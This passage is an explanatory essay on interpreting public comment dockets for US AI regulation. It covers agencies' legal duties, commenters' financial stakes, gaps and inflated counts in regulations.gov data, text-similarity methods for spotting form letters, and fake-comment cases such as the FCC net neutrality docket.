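# Reading public comments on AI rules when commenters have money at stake

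## What a comment docket is and what an agency must do with it

In the United States, Congress writes many laws in broad terms and leaves federal agencies to fill in the details through rules, which bind people and companies much as laws do. Before issuing a rule, an agency usually has to publish a draft and let anyone comment on it in writing. The agency keeps the draft, supporting documents and comments in a public file called a docket, most often on regulations.gov.

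Dockets on artificial intelligence hold letters from AI developers, trade associations, news publishers, artists, universities, state governments and thousands of private citizens. Some of the best-informed letters come from interested commenters, meaning people or organisations that stand to gain or lose money from the outcome, directly or through a funder. An AI company knows better than any regulator what a reporting requirement would cost it, but it also has a reason to overstate that cost. It is difficult to use what such commenters know while allowing for their motives. How much the agency helps readers do this depends on the legal procedure behind the docket.

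### From proposed rule to court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets out the usual procedure for making federal rules, called notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule and its legal authority for acting in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. It then takes written comments, commonly for 30 to 60 days. After the deadline, staff review the comments, and the agency can revise the rule, drop it or go ahead. If it goes ahead, it publishes a final rule with a statement of its reasons. The Act requires only a "concise general" statement, but the explanations attached to major rules can run to hundreds of pages, mostly because people or companies harmed by a rule can sue. A court can set the rule aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious" if the agency ignored an important side of the problem or gave reasons that do not fit the evidence.

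The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to consider the comments it receives, and courts have read into this a duty to respond to significant comments, meaning those that raise a point that, if true, could change the rule. An agency can ignore a letter that merely opposes the rule or is about another subject, but it must answer a plausible objection to its calculations. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that one proposal might draw thousands of significant comments, and that a court may strike down a rule because the agency failed to respond to them. That risk is Ascher's main worry about agencies using AI to read comments.

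The Supreme Court applied the duty strictly in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The Environmental Protection Agency had found that 23 states lacked adequate plans to keep their ozone pollution from drifting downwind, and it proposed a single federal plan for all of them. To set the limits, its staff calculated how much industry in those states could cut pollution before further cuts became too expensive. Some commenters warned that the results might change if some states dropped out of the plan. Several states did drop out after lower courts put EPA's rejection of 12 state plans on hold. EPA had added a clause to the final rule that kept the plan in force in whichever states remained. The Court suspended the plan by a 5–4 vote, finding that EPA had probably failed to explain why limits calculated for 23 states still made sense for fewer.

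Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the commenters had barely raised this objection and that EPA's method did not seem to depend on the number of states. Both sides accepted the duty but disagreed over whether a few lines in a very large record were enough to trigger it. The majority did not hold that the limits were wrong, only that EPA owed an explanation.

Lawyers for interested commenters know this, so they often write comments on a proposed rule for both the agency's staff and a judge who might read them later. A commenter may raise an objection because they believe it or because it might be useful in a lawsuit, and readers can rarely tell which from the text alone.

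### Why comments are not votes

Nothing in this procedure involves a count. Ten thousand copies of one letter raise one set of points and call for one answer.

A single comment can represent many parties, as a July 2026 docket shows. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends. The FTC (2026) announcement said such conduct may deceive consumers and singled out Colorado's AI law as one that appears to push companies into it. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026) replied in one letter on behalf of 21 attorneys general, including Colorado's. The docket counts that letter as one comment, the same as a two-line note from a private citizen. The letter is dated July 31, the deadline, so it cannot be among the 40 comments that the Federal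 Register's record of the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) listed as of July 26.

A low comment count does not amount to consent either. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers of the largest AI models. The law firm Hinckley Allen, in *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*, counted only 50 comments at the close and told clients to expect a final rule within months. No final rule came, and AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, still listed the proposal as unfinished that November. The 2024 election mattered more than anything in the docket, because the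 proposal rested on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes as "now-repealed".

A large volume of letters can still carry political weight, and an agency head may well care about it, but the law does not require the agency to.

### Rules, requests for information and guidance

A request for information, or RFI, appears on the same website as a proposed rule, with the same sort of PDF attachments, but the agency hasn't proposed anything. It asks questions and can use or ignore the answers as it likes, and it doesn't have to reply to anyone. No final rule follows directly, so there is no statement of reasons and nothing for a court to set aside. Notices titled "request for comment" or "notice of inquiry" usually work the same way.

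Draft guidance and policy statements also fall outside the duty. An agency uses them to announce how it reads a law it already enforces, and the Administrative Procedure Act exempts them from notice and comment. Agencies often invite comments anyway. TechFreedom's *Letter re Deceptive AI Policy Statement Public Comments* (2026) urged the FTC to invite comments four months before the agency did so, citing a 2019 executive order and a 2007 White House bulletin on guidance. The bulletin directs agencies to answer comments on guidance with large economic effects, but a commenter who gets no answer cannot enforce it in court.

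An agency that issues an interim final rule puts it into force before taking comments, which reverses the usual order. BIS did this in November 2026 with a rule on remote access to advanced AI chips.

Most federal AI dockets have not been proposals for binding rules. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) searched the Federal Register for AI notices and kept 40 dockets, at 10 agencies, that had led to a government response. They list guidance documents, white papers and reports as typical responses. The best-known dockets fit that description. In the table, the counts for the Copyright Office and for the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department office, are the agencies' own round figures. The count for the AI Action Plan comes from *Comments Received in Response to: Request for Information*, a web page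 of NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. NITRD staff had already removed duplicates. The "hundreds" for the 2025 White House request comes from Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape*, which gives no other figure.

| Opened | Agency | Kind of notice | Comments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | NTIA | Request for comment on AI accountability | More than 1,400 | Report, March 2024 |
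| August 2023 | Copyright Office | Notice of inquiry on AI and copyright | More than 10,000 | Report in three parts, 2024–25 |
| February 2024 | NTIA | Request for comment on open model weights | More than 300 | Report, July 2024, advising monitoring and no immediate restrictions |
| September 2024 | BIS | Proposed rule on reporting by AI developers | 50 | No final rule; the order behind it repealed |
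| February 2025 | White House science office | RFI on the AI Action Plan | 10,068 | Action Plan, July 2025 |
| September 2025 | White House science office | RFI on regulations that hinder AI | Hundreds | Input to the search for rules to cut |
| July 2026 | FTC | Proposed policy statement on AI accuracy | 40 five days before the close | No final version known by mid-August 2026 |
| Autumn 2026 | Treasury | Proposed rule on investment abroad | Open to December 7, 2026 | Pending |
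| November 2026 | BIS | Interim final rule on remote access to AI chips | Open to January 19, 2027 | In force since November 19, 2026 |

The last two rows list the binding federal proceedings on AI still taking comments in early December 2026. Both concern national security. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) would require Americans to notify the government of some investments in sensitive foreign technology and would prohibit others. The programme it extends already covers semiconductors, quantum computing and AI, and has received about 100 notifications in 21 months.

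The chip rule requires a licence when an exporter knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre selling large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Commenters have less leverage than in an ordinary rulemaking, because in 2018 Congress exempted export controls from the notice-and-comment and court-review parts of the Administrative Procedure Act. They are also writing to an agency that did not draft the rule. BIS (2026) said in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

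Much federal AI policy never gets a docket. The same chip rule formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, but Commerce had already announced by press release in May 2025, a few days before the scheme's comment period ended, that it would stop enforcing it. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, ruled that the press release was itself a rule, at least under the law that makes agencies submit new rules to Congress (GAO, 2026; summarised by the law firm Pillsbury). *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described a voluntary scheme for government review of the newest AI models before release. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a federal task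 force was shaping the government's relationship with developers. Outsiders cannot read who asked for what in such a process, as they can in a docket. States do write binding AI rules through public comment, as California's privacy agency did for automated decisions.

### What the kind of notice means for a reader

When an agency finishes a rule, its specialists have gone through the comments, and they explain which significant objections were raised, which ones persuaded them and why. A reader may disagree with the agency, which has its own interests to defend, but can start from a list of points that somebody has tested. An RFI docket has no such list, so readers must do all the checking themselves. If the eventual report doesn't mention a commenter's claim, the staff may have found it false or irrelevant, or may never have read it.

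What an agency asks also affects the comments it gets. A proposed rule gives everyone the same text to respond to, whereas a request for information gives them only a topic. In the autumn of 2025 the White House science office asked which regulations hold AI back, and Axios found that industry groups embraced the invitation "fully". Many asked for federal law to override state AI laws and for faster permits for data centres. The number of such requests is a poor measure of what informed people think about AI regulation, because people who thought the existing rules too weak had less reason to write. Some still did, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group that asked for mandatory independent audits of high-risk AI systems.

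The public file may also be missing the most useful evidence. In its 2024 reporting proposal (Federal Register, 2024), BIS let companies file a confidential version of a comment alongside a public one. A firm would put details of its costs or security in the confidential version. Treasury, by contrast, warned in 2026 that it would publish everything, including business secrets. This lets readers see all the evidence the agency receives, but companies probably leave more out.

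### Kinds of financial stake

Money can enter a comment in at least five ways, and a single commenter may have several of these stakes at once.

- A rule costs money to obey. BIS put the burden of its 2024 proposal at 5,000 hours a year in total and expected it to reach somewhere between zero and 15 companies. CCIA (2024), the comment of a trade association for large technology firms, worked with 15 companies and an average of 333 hours each, and objected that this "vastly underestimates" the effort. It wanted reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly. CCIA's members would bear the cost, so its motive is plain, but the objection could be right all the same. The average is only as good as the guess about numbers: with five companies, the same total gives 1,000 hours each. State rules draw similar complaints. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce about Colorado's draft AI rules, Crenshaw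 (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months before the duties begin and for a published estimate of their cost.

- A rule can also help a company by hurting its rivals more, and this stake is harder to spot because the commenter may be asking for regulation. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of AI companies that want more safety regulation while seeking exemptions from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits to AI development. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but it does not prove bad faith. A company that truly wanted to slow down, and feared that competitors would not, would need the same exemption.

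- Copyright holders want payment when developers train AI on their work, and developers want to train without paying. In the 2025 White House docket the News/Media Alliance, which represents publishers, asked the administration to promote licensing agreements, which would bring its members income. The R Street Institute, a centre-right think tank, wanted the government to treat training as fair use, meaning that no licence would be necessary.

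- Some firms sell the work that a rule would make compulsory. The mandatory audits that the Center for Democracy and Technology requested would create steady business for auditors, consultants and makers of compliance software. That gives such firms a reason to support the request, whatever the merits of audits. NTIA's 2023 docket on AI accountability, which asked directly about audits and certification, is an obvious place to look for them.

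- A nonprofit may have nothing to sell and still depend on a donor who cares about the result. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, welcomed the BIS reporting proposal as a "promising first step". Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. This is a weaker stake than the others, since the institute would not earn anything from the rule, and a donor may well have chosen it because it already held these views. A group that has to renew its grants every year is in a more exposed position, because a change of mind could cost it its income.

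## Collecting the comments and counting them

The public copy of the comments in a docket often differs from what the agency received.

### Where agencies keep comments

Most federal comments are on regulations.gov, which the General Services Administration runs. *How Many Comments is a Lot* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) counts more than 200 agencies that use the site and 129 that do not. Some agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Reserve, have their own systems and don't usually copy their comments to regulations.gov. A search of the site can therefore miss very large dockets. For example, the SEC had received more than 170,000 letters by August 8 on its proposal to let companies report their finances twice a year instead of quarterly, according to MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*.

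The responses to the AI Action Plan request are also in a collection of PDFs on NITRD's website. NITRD staff removed duplicates, off-topic submissions, and any proprietary, copyrighted or sensitive personal material. Outsiders can't tell from the collection how many copies of a letter arrived.

A person can read a docket of 50 comments in a browser. For larger dockets, GSA offers a documented data interface that lets a program request comments in bulk. Comments belong to individual documents within a docket, so the program has to list the documents and then request the comments on each one. It can page through only 5,000 comments at a time. To get the next block, it requests everything modified at or after the time of the last comment it received, so a few comments arrive twice. The site reports those times in Universal Time but reads the times in requests as US Eastern, so a program that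 doesn't convert them will skip four hours of records in summer. Two free projects, Mirrulations and Spicy Regs, have already copied the site's data, and most readers would do better to start with those copies.

### What the public copy leaves out

A comment appears on regulations.gov only after the agency approves it, and agencies differ in what they post. GAO found in 2019 that some kept part of their comments elsewhere, for example in email archives, and that practice varied even within a single agency. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2021) warned that some agencies do not post every copy of a duplicated letter, and that nobody has to verify the names commenters give. Agencies have since described their practices more fully, but the practices still differ. Tran and colleagues had to file a Freedom of Information Act request for 146 comments on AI that agencies had not published.

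Names of organisations are often missing too, which makes it harder to tell who has money at stake. GSA lets each agency decide whether the public can see the organisation field. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded*, studied comments to EPA and found the field empty throughout the bulk data, so they had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual wrote it. One set of rules attributed 28.6% of comments to organisations, and a stricter set attributed 14.4%.

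The largest gap is missing comment text. The comment box holds at most 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, so anyone with a long argument attaches a file. The interface leaves out attachments unless the program requests them. Fan and Yao found that 446,653 (56.8%) of the 786,197 comments EPA received from 2010 to 2022 had their text only in an attachment. An analysis of the comment box alone would miss the text of more than half of these comments, including those from many of the organisations with the most at stake.

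This problem is fixable. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 92.4% of a sample of 1,769 attachments, using ordinary software first and optical character recognition (which reads text from images of pages) where that failed. The failures came disproportionately from organisations and from dockets dating from before 2010, so even the repaired data slightly over-represent individuals.

### Received and posted

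Until September 2026, any visitor could change the number of "comments received" on a regulations.gov docket. The site asked people who attached a file whether it contained comments from more than one person or entity. The question made sense, since a campaign group might upload thousands of signed letters as one file. But a filer who ticked "yes" could enter any number from 1 to 999,999, and the site added it to the docket's total.

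In *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*, Haddad and Marcum (2026) describe a Bureau of Land Management docket about wilderness that showed 310 comments on the morning of July 16. They then filed one comment there on behalf of 999,999 entities, and the next day the total was over a million.

Haddad and Marcum were challenging a widely reported count of comments on a proposed federal grants rule from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). McKenzie (2026) reported 496,769 comments at the close on July 13, of which OMB had posted just over 50,000. A few days earlier, Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* had treated the unposted comments, then more than 200,000, as real letters awaiting publication. Haddad and Marcum replied that the true number of comments was probably close to what OMB had already posted. They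 were right that the count was flawed, but too confident that few letters were waiting. OMB eventually posted 164,654 comments, so the backlog had held more than 100,000 letters. The other 332,000 or so never appeared. Some of them may be genuine signatures bundled into files, because the old count included both real and invented signatures.

GSA removed the question on September 4 and relabelled the total six days later. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, dated the changes from archived copies of the site's code. GSA did not correct the old totals, so the wilderness docket still shows 1,037,743 comments received and 4,477 posted.

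To see how often other people had used the flaw, Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most of them, the number of comments received was close to the number posted. The oddest exception was a maintenance order for a single Airbus model, with 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. They couldn't prove that someone had typed in a false number, but they had no other explanation.

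A reader who replied to the first post had audited every attachment from 2005 to 2020 that claimed to carry more than 99 comments. None of the inflated claims came from established organisations, which have reputations to protect with the agencies they lobby. I expect most companies and trade associations in AI dockets don't inflate their counts either, though nobody seems to have checked.

A wide gap between comments received and comments posted can also have a harmless explanation. The comment period for EPA's proposed rule on which waters federal law protects closed in October 2026, after the fix, with 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted. EPA posts one record for each mass comment campaign, in which one sponsor organises many identical or nearly identical letters. The political scientist Steven Balla told Federal News Network that each record lists the number of letters and the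 sponsor, if EPA knows it, and includes a sample letter.

A comment count is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers comments received or posted, as of what date, and how the agency treats copies. The 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan exclude duplicates. The Copyright Office's "more than 10,000" may include them, so readers can't tell from the two figures which notice drew more people.

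### A few very large dockets

Even accurate counts are hard to interpret without knowing how many comments a docket usually gets. Marcum and Paine, former federal officials who handled public comments, analysed 19.77 million published comments in 62,432 rulemaking dockets. The average is about 317 per docket, but most dockets draw far fewer, and a small number of very large ones account for much of the total.

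Docket sizes roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in size cuts the number of dockets by about the same factor, though a strict power law no longer fits the recent years. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithms of the sizes form a bell shape, fits about as well. The choice of curve matters for predicting the next record docket, but both curves have a "heavy tail" of very large dockets.

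The tail of the distribution is getting heavier. Agencies published an average of 46,000 comments a year from 2000 to 2007, 279,000 from 2008 to 2015, and 1.52 million from 2016 to 2025, without a matching increase in the number of dockets. The early figures are unreliable because agencies moved to the site gradually and sometimes misdated old files, but that could hardly explain a thirtyfold rise. The dataset leaves out the FCC, whose proposals on net neutrality drew more than 20 million comments, mostly from bots, which is more than the entire dataset contains.

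By these standards, a docket of 10,000 comments is unusual but no longer remarkable. Most AI dockets are much smaller, so one large docket can dominate a pooled sample.

### From 208 search results to 2,664 comments

Tran and colleagues pooled AI dockets and described their filters in enough detail to follow. The 3,246 in the table comes from subtraction.

| Step | What it removes | What remains |
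|---|---|---|
| Search the Federal Register for eight AI terms | Notices that use none of them | 208 results |
| Read each notice | Notices not strongly related to AI, and dockets that led to no government response | 40 dockets with 13,698 comments |
| Require at least two pages | 10,452 comments | 3,246 |
| Remove unreadable files, supplementary attachments and copies | 582 items | 2,664 comments |

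The eight search terms included "artificial intelligence", "large language model" and "open model weights". The search would miss a notice about automated decisions or advanced chips that used none of the eight. It also leaves out state proceedings, because the Federal Register carries only federal notices.

The requirement of a government response is more troublesome. Tran and colleagues wanted dockets where an agency had seriously engaged with the comments. But an agency may never respond to comments on a proposal it abandons, and some commenters may have wanted it abandoned. This test would probably exclude the BIS proposal on reporting by AI developers, which ended without a final rule. A study that uses the test can describe the evidence commenters submit, but it would tend to miss cases where opposition succeeded.

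The total of 13,698 also looks low. The AI Action Plan request and the Copyright Office inquiry each drew more than 10,000 comments, so the total must leave out some or all of the comments on at least one of them. If all 10,068 Action Plan responses are in the total, they make up nearly three-quarters of it.

After the two-page minimum, the remaining filters removed comparatively little. Tran and colleagues took out spreadsheets and images with no usable text, along with reports and news articles that people had attached to their letters. They also removed near-duplicates, though the two-page minimum had probably already removed most campaign letters. All the remaining comments were PDFs. The statistical model covers all 2,664 of them but lists only 26 of the 40 dockets, so the other 14 contributed nothing to the results.

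### When to drop short comments

The two-page minimum removed 10,452 comments, 76% of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of them. Tran and colleagues had no information on who wrote the other 2,125, but classified 2,024 of those as form comments, with a median length of 113 words.

Cutting the original 13,698 comments to 2,664 changed who was in the data. Individuals wrote at least 60% of the original comments. In the final set, businesses are the largest group, with 709 comments, so individuals can make up at most 27%. The final set mainly represents organisations.

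I think the filter is reasonable for Tran and colleagues' question, which was what evidence commenters cite, because a letter of 113 words rarely cites any. Earlier research on EPA rules also found that very short comments seldom contain much substance. Someone with two weeks to find the arguments an agency must answer would probably begin with the long letters too.

The same set of comments is a poor basis for describing public opinion or estimating what share of commenters want AI regulated. The filter can also miss evidence of harm. An illustrator who has lost clients to an image generator can say so in four sentences, and those sentences may be the only first-hand evidence of that harm in the docket. A comment's legal significance doesn't depend on its length either, as the dispute over a few lines of comment in *Ohio v. EPA* showed. A page is also a crude unit, since a letterhead and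 a list of signatories can push a short letter onto a second page.

People who write short comments also differ from those who write long ones. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Bridging the Participation Gap* examined all 52,715 comments on five climate and energy rules and found a wide gap between experienced organisations that comment repeatedly and individuals who take part directly or through small community groups. Filtering out short comments tends to keep the experienced organisations.

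Dropping short comments is easier to defend if they add nothing to the long ones. Judge-Lord argues in *Public Pressure* that most public comments belong to organised campaigns and work more like signatures on a petition, nearly all of them supporting some group's more sophisticated lobbying. If so, a reader can record them as a number beside the sponsor's long letter and lose few arguments. But the pattern may not hold in every docket. Tech Policy Press classed only about 16% of the first 51,000 or so comments on the grants rule as form letters. Both findings can be true, because people mobilised by a campaign may still write in their own words and may include facts that the sponsor left out.

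Readers can test a length filter on their own docket by reading a random sample of the comments it removed. Suppose someone reads 300 of the 10,452 short comments and finds none that raises a new point. A standard rule of thumb, dividing three by the sample size, gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the short comments do. About 100 of them could still raise a new point, so a reader looking for rare harms needs a larger sample or a keyword search of all the short comments.

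## Finding form letters, mass campaigns and false names

Software can quickly find copied comments in a docket, but methods differ in what they count as a copy. None of them shows whether the person named at the bottom of a letter wrote it or even knows about it.

### Comparing two letters

Exact matching is the simplest method. Tran and colleagues put every comment into lower case, removed stray spaces and formatting marks, and then looked within each docket for comments with identical full text. This method needs no threshold and almost never produces a false match. But it misses many copies, because a single changed character prevents a match and people who sign the same letter usually have different names.

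Character similarity allows for small changes. It counts the characters that someone would have to insert or delete to turn one text into the other, and sets that number against the total length:

similarity = 1 − (insertions + deletions) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Tran and colleagues treated any pair that scored above 0.90 as near-duplicates. For example, "AI systems were trained on our work without our consent" has 55 characters, and the same sentence with "my" in place of "our" has 53, for a total of 108. Each swap deletes three characters and inserts two, so the two swaps take ten edits. The score is 1 − 10/108, or 0.91, so the sentences count as near-duplicates.

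Shared word sequences give the opposite answer. This method cuts each text into overlapping runs of three words ("AI systems were", "systems were trained" and so on) and compares the two sets of runs:

similarity = runs found in both texts ÷ different runs found in either

Each version of the sentence has eight runs. Only the first three match, because every later run contains one of the swapped words. The two versions have 13 different runs between them, so the score is 3/13, or 0.23. People who remove duplicates from web text often set the threshold near 0.8, so the score is far too low for this method to count the sentences as duplicates.

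The character method can go badly wrong on short texts, though most readers would agree with its result here. "The agency should adopt this rule" and "The agency should not adopt this rule" mean opposite things, but their similarity score is 0.94 when compared by characters and 0.29 when compared by three-word runs.

Longer runs are better at catching campaigns. Judge-Lord matched millions of comments to the groups behind them with techniques from plagiarism detection. One such technique slides a ten-word window along each letter and marks every word that falls inside a ten-word phrase also found in the other letter:

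share of A found in B = marked words in A ÷ all words in A

People seldom write the same ten words in a row by chance, so even one match is worth checking. An analyst can rank letters by the share of their text that matches other letters instead of setting a cutoff. False alarms usually come from passages that both writers copied from another source, such as the title of a report or a question in the agency's notice. Removing the notice's wording before comparing letters prevents many of these.

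The table shows all three measures for the two pairs above and for two invented pairs of ordinary length, assuming six characters per word, including the space.

| Pair of texts | Character similarity | Three-word runs | Words inside a shared ten-word phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The "our" and "my" sentences | 0.91 | 0.23 | None |
| "Should adopt" and "should not adopt" | 0.94 | 0.29 | Too short to measure |
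| A 400-word letter and a copy with five scattered words changed | 0.99 | 0.93 | 99% |
| A 400-word letter and a copy with 200 words added at the end | 0.80 | 0.67 | 100% of the short letter, 67% of the long one |

All three measures agree when a full-length letter differs from its copy by a few words. The sentence about consent is a hard case mainly because it is so short.

The last row matters more in practice, because campaign websites often invite people to add a paragraph of their own. A 0.90 threshold on characters treats a form letter with 200 added words as an independent comment, while the ten-word method finds the whole form letter inside it. The character threshold undercounts the campaign, but it also keeps the 200 new words among the comments that somebody will read, so whether its result is a mistake depends on the purpose.

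Tran and colleagues checked their threshold by reading 40 of the exact matches and all 47 near-duplicate pairs, and found only trivial differences. This is good evidence of high precision, meaning that the pairs the software flagged really were copies. But they read only pairs above the threshold, so they did not measure recall, the share of all copies that the software found. Reading some pairs that scored between 0.75 and 0.90 would have tested that.

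### Comparing thousands or millions of letters

Comparing every letter with every other takes much more computing as the number of letters grows. The 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan make about 51 million pairs, which a single computer can handle, but a docket of 22 million comments makes about 242 trillion.

The standard shortcut is MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder devised in the 1990s to find duplicate pages for the AltaVista search engine. It uses the same runs of three or more words. A hash function turns each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for that run, and the computer keeps only the smallest number from each letter. Across two letters, the smallest number is equally likely to come from any of their distinct runs. The letters have the same smallest number exactly when that number comes from a run they share, so the chance of a match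 equals their score on shared runs.

Repeating this with 128 different hash functions gives each letter a fingerprint of 128 numbers. The fraction of positions where two fingerprints match estimates the true score J, with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/128). When the true score is 0.8, the standard error is about 0.035, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.73 and 0.87.

The fingerprints also let the computer skip most pairs. It can split each fingerprint into 16 blocks of eight numbers and compare only letters that agree on at least one whole block. A pair with score J has a 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶ chance of doing so, which is 95% at a score of 0.8, 6% at 0.5 and almost nothing at 0.23. This misses one in 20 pairs that score 0.8, but that rarely matters in a campaign of thousands, because a letter that isn't matched with one copy will be matched with plenty of others.

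None of these methods works on letters that make the same points in different words. For that, analysts use a language model to turn each letter into a list of several hundred numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two lists:

similarity = (u · v) ÷ (|u| × |v|)

A score of 1 means the lists point the same way. Clustering software then groups letters whose scores are high. People often try thresholds between 0.8 and 0.9, but a threshold that works for one model can be useless for another, so someone has to set it by reading pairs of letters from the docket. The typical error is grouping letters from strangers who happen to agree. Letters for and against the same proposal can also end up in one cluster because they share a subject. Embeddings are therefore useful for sorting arguments but weak evidence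 that anyone coordinated the letters. Tran and colleagues avoided them for this job because they wanted to remove only copied text.

### The artists' letters in the AI Action Plan docket

Tran and colleagues print two letters as an example of near-duplicates. One is from an employed artist in the animation industry who fears for middle-class jobs, and the other is from the owner of a small animation company who fears for small businesses. The passages are otherwise almost the same, and both open with "I am an everyday American".

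The illustrator Szymczak (2025) used the same wording in a letter to the AI Action Plan docket. The letter closely follows the small-business version, with visual design in place of animation. It then asks the government to require creators' consent before AI systems use their work, encourage a market in licences, and make AI companies disclose their training data and label AI-generated content.

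Nothing in the letter or its submission record identifies an organiser. The record gives the sender's name, a tracking number and the date of receipt, March 15, 2025, which was the deadline. It lists the submission type as "API", meaning the letter came through regulations.gov's programming interface. That interface makes mass submissions easier, according to *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a set of recommendations from ACUS, the federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure. A letter forwarded by a campaign website would fit the label, but ordinary comments may carry it too. The letter's demands are common among groups that represent creators and copyright holders, which narrows down who might have written the template but doesn't identify the writer.

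All three letters say that the writer made a decent living "until recently". That sentence comes from a template the three people agreed to send, so the letters are not independent accounts of lost income, though they look that way when read separately. Each writer may well have lost work, but the template doesn't show how much or when, which the agency could have asked them.

### Campaigns, false names and AI-written letters

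The artists' letters were organised, and there is no sign that anyone used a name without permission. An organised campaign, a falsely attributed comment and an AI-written comment can each occur without the others, though press coverage often treats them as one problem. For example, someone can file a single letter in a stranger's name without being part of a campaign. If someone asks a chatbot to write up their views, checks the result and sends it, the comment is AI-written but still entirely their own.

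ACUS also distinguishes three kinds of comments. Mass comments are submitted in large volumes, computer-generated comments have substance produced by software, and falsely attributed comments were not submitted by the person named on them. ACUS adds that an agency may receive all three in one docket and should not treat them alike.

Campaigns, false names and machine-written text each require different evidence. Matching text can reveal a campaign. Finding a false name means contacting the person named. Identifying machine-written text takes statistical detectors, which have their own problems. Most mistakes in reporting on dockets come from treating one kind of evidence as proof of something else, as the two best-known cases show.

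### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. New York's attorney general spent several years investigating the comments on the proposal and found that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million were fake, according to Arbel's *New York Attorney General* (2021), an Associated Press report.

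There were fake comments on both sides. Broadband for America, an industry group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, sponsored a $4.2 million campaign that produced more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal, at about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal. About 1.6 million more opposed repeal, many with addresses outside the United States, and investigators did not identify their source.

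The industry campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketers, to recruit real supporters with gift cards and sweepstakes entries. According to Route Fifty's *3 Companies Settle Over Millions of Fake Comments on FCC’s Net Neutrality* (2021), nearly all of them made up the responses. They reused names and addresses they already held, and one used data from a breach posted online. Internal documents showed that the organisers wanted to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal.

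The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that the companies had not broken New York law, but they criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role. Three lead generators, responsible for more than 5.3 million of the fakes, agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more settled for $615,000 two years later (Insurance Journal, 2023), long after the FCC had repealed the rules.

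Route Fifty described nearly all 22 million comments as fraudulent, but Arbel's totals leave more than 4 million that the investigators did not call fake. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (Balla, Bull, Dooling and colleagues, 2022) reports 9.3 million comments under false identities. That is the sum of the 7.7 million and the 1.6 million, so it seems to cover only the fakes that opposed repeal.

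The fraud left obvious signs. Balla and colleagues report that only about 6% of the comments were unique. On nine occasions, more than 75,000 comments entered the docket in the same second. A consulting firm found that about a third came from disposable email domains. In *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming* (2021), Farrell and Schneier argued that investigators caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI would soon produce convincing comments in bulk.

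Lawyers disagree about how much harm such comments do. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the reaction "over-wrought" and blames it on a misunderstanding of what notice and comment is for. Balla and colleagues saw no crisis for the regulatory state. Both are right about the law, since comments are not votes. But even a single letter under a false name can do damage. A comment signed by a nurse, describing how a hospital's AI system misreads scans, is useful only if the nurse exists. ACUS makes the same point about commenters who claim first-hand knowledge. The article by Balla and colleagues and the ACUS advice both appeared before ChatGPT, when convincingly varied comments were much harder to produce.

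### The Southern California air board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against two rules that would have pushed manufacturers to sell fewer gas heaters and more electric ones. Most items on the board's agenda draw fewer than ten comments, but the district received more than 20,000 emails opposing these rules before the vote.

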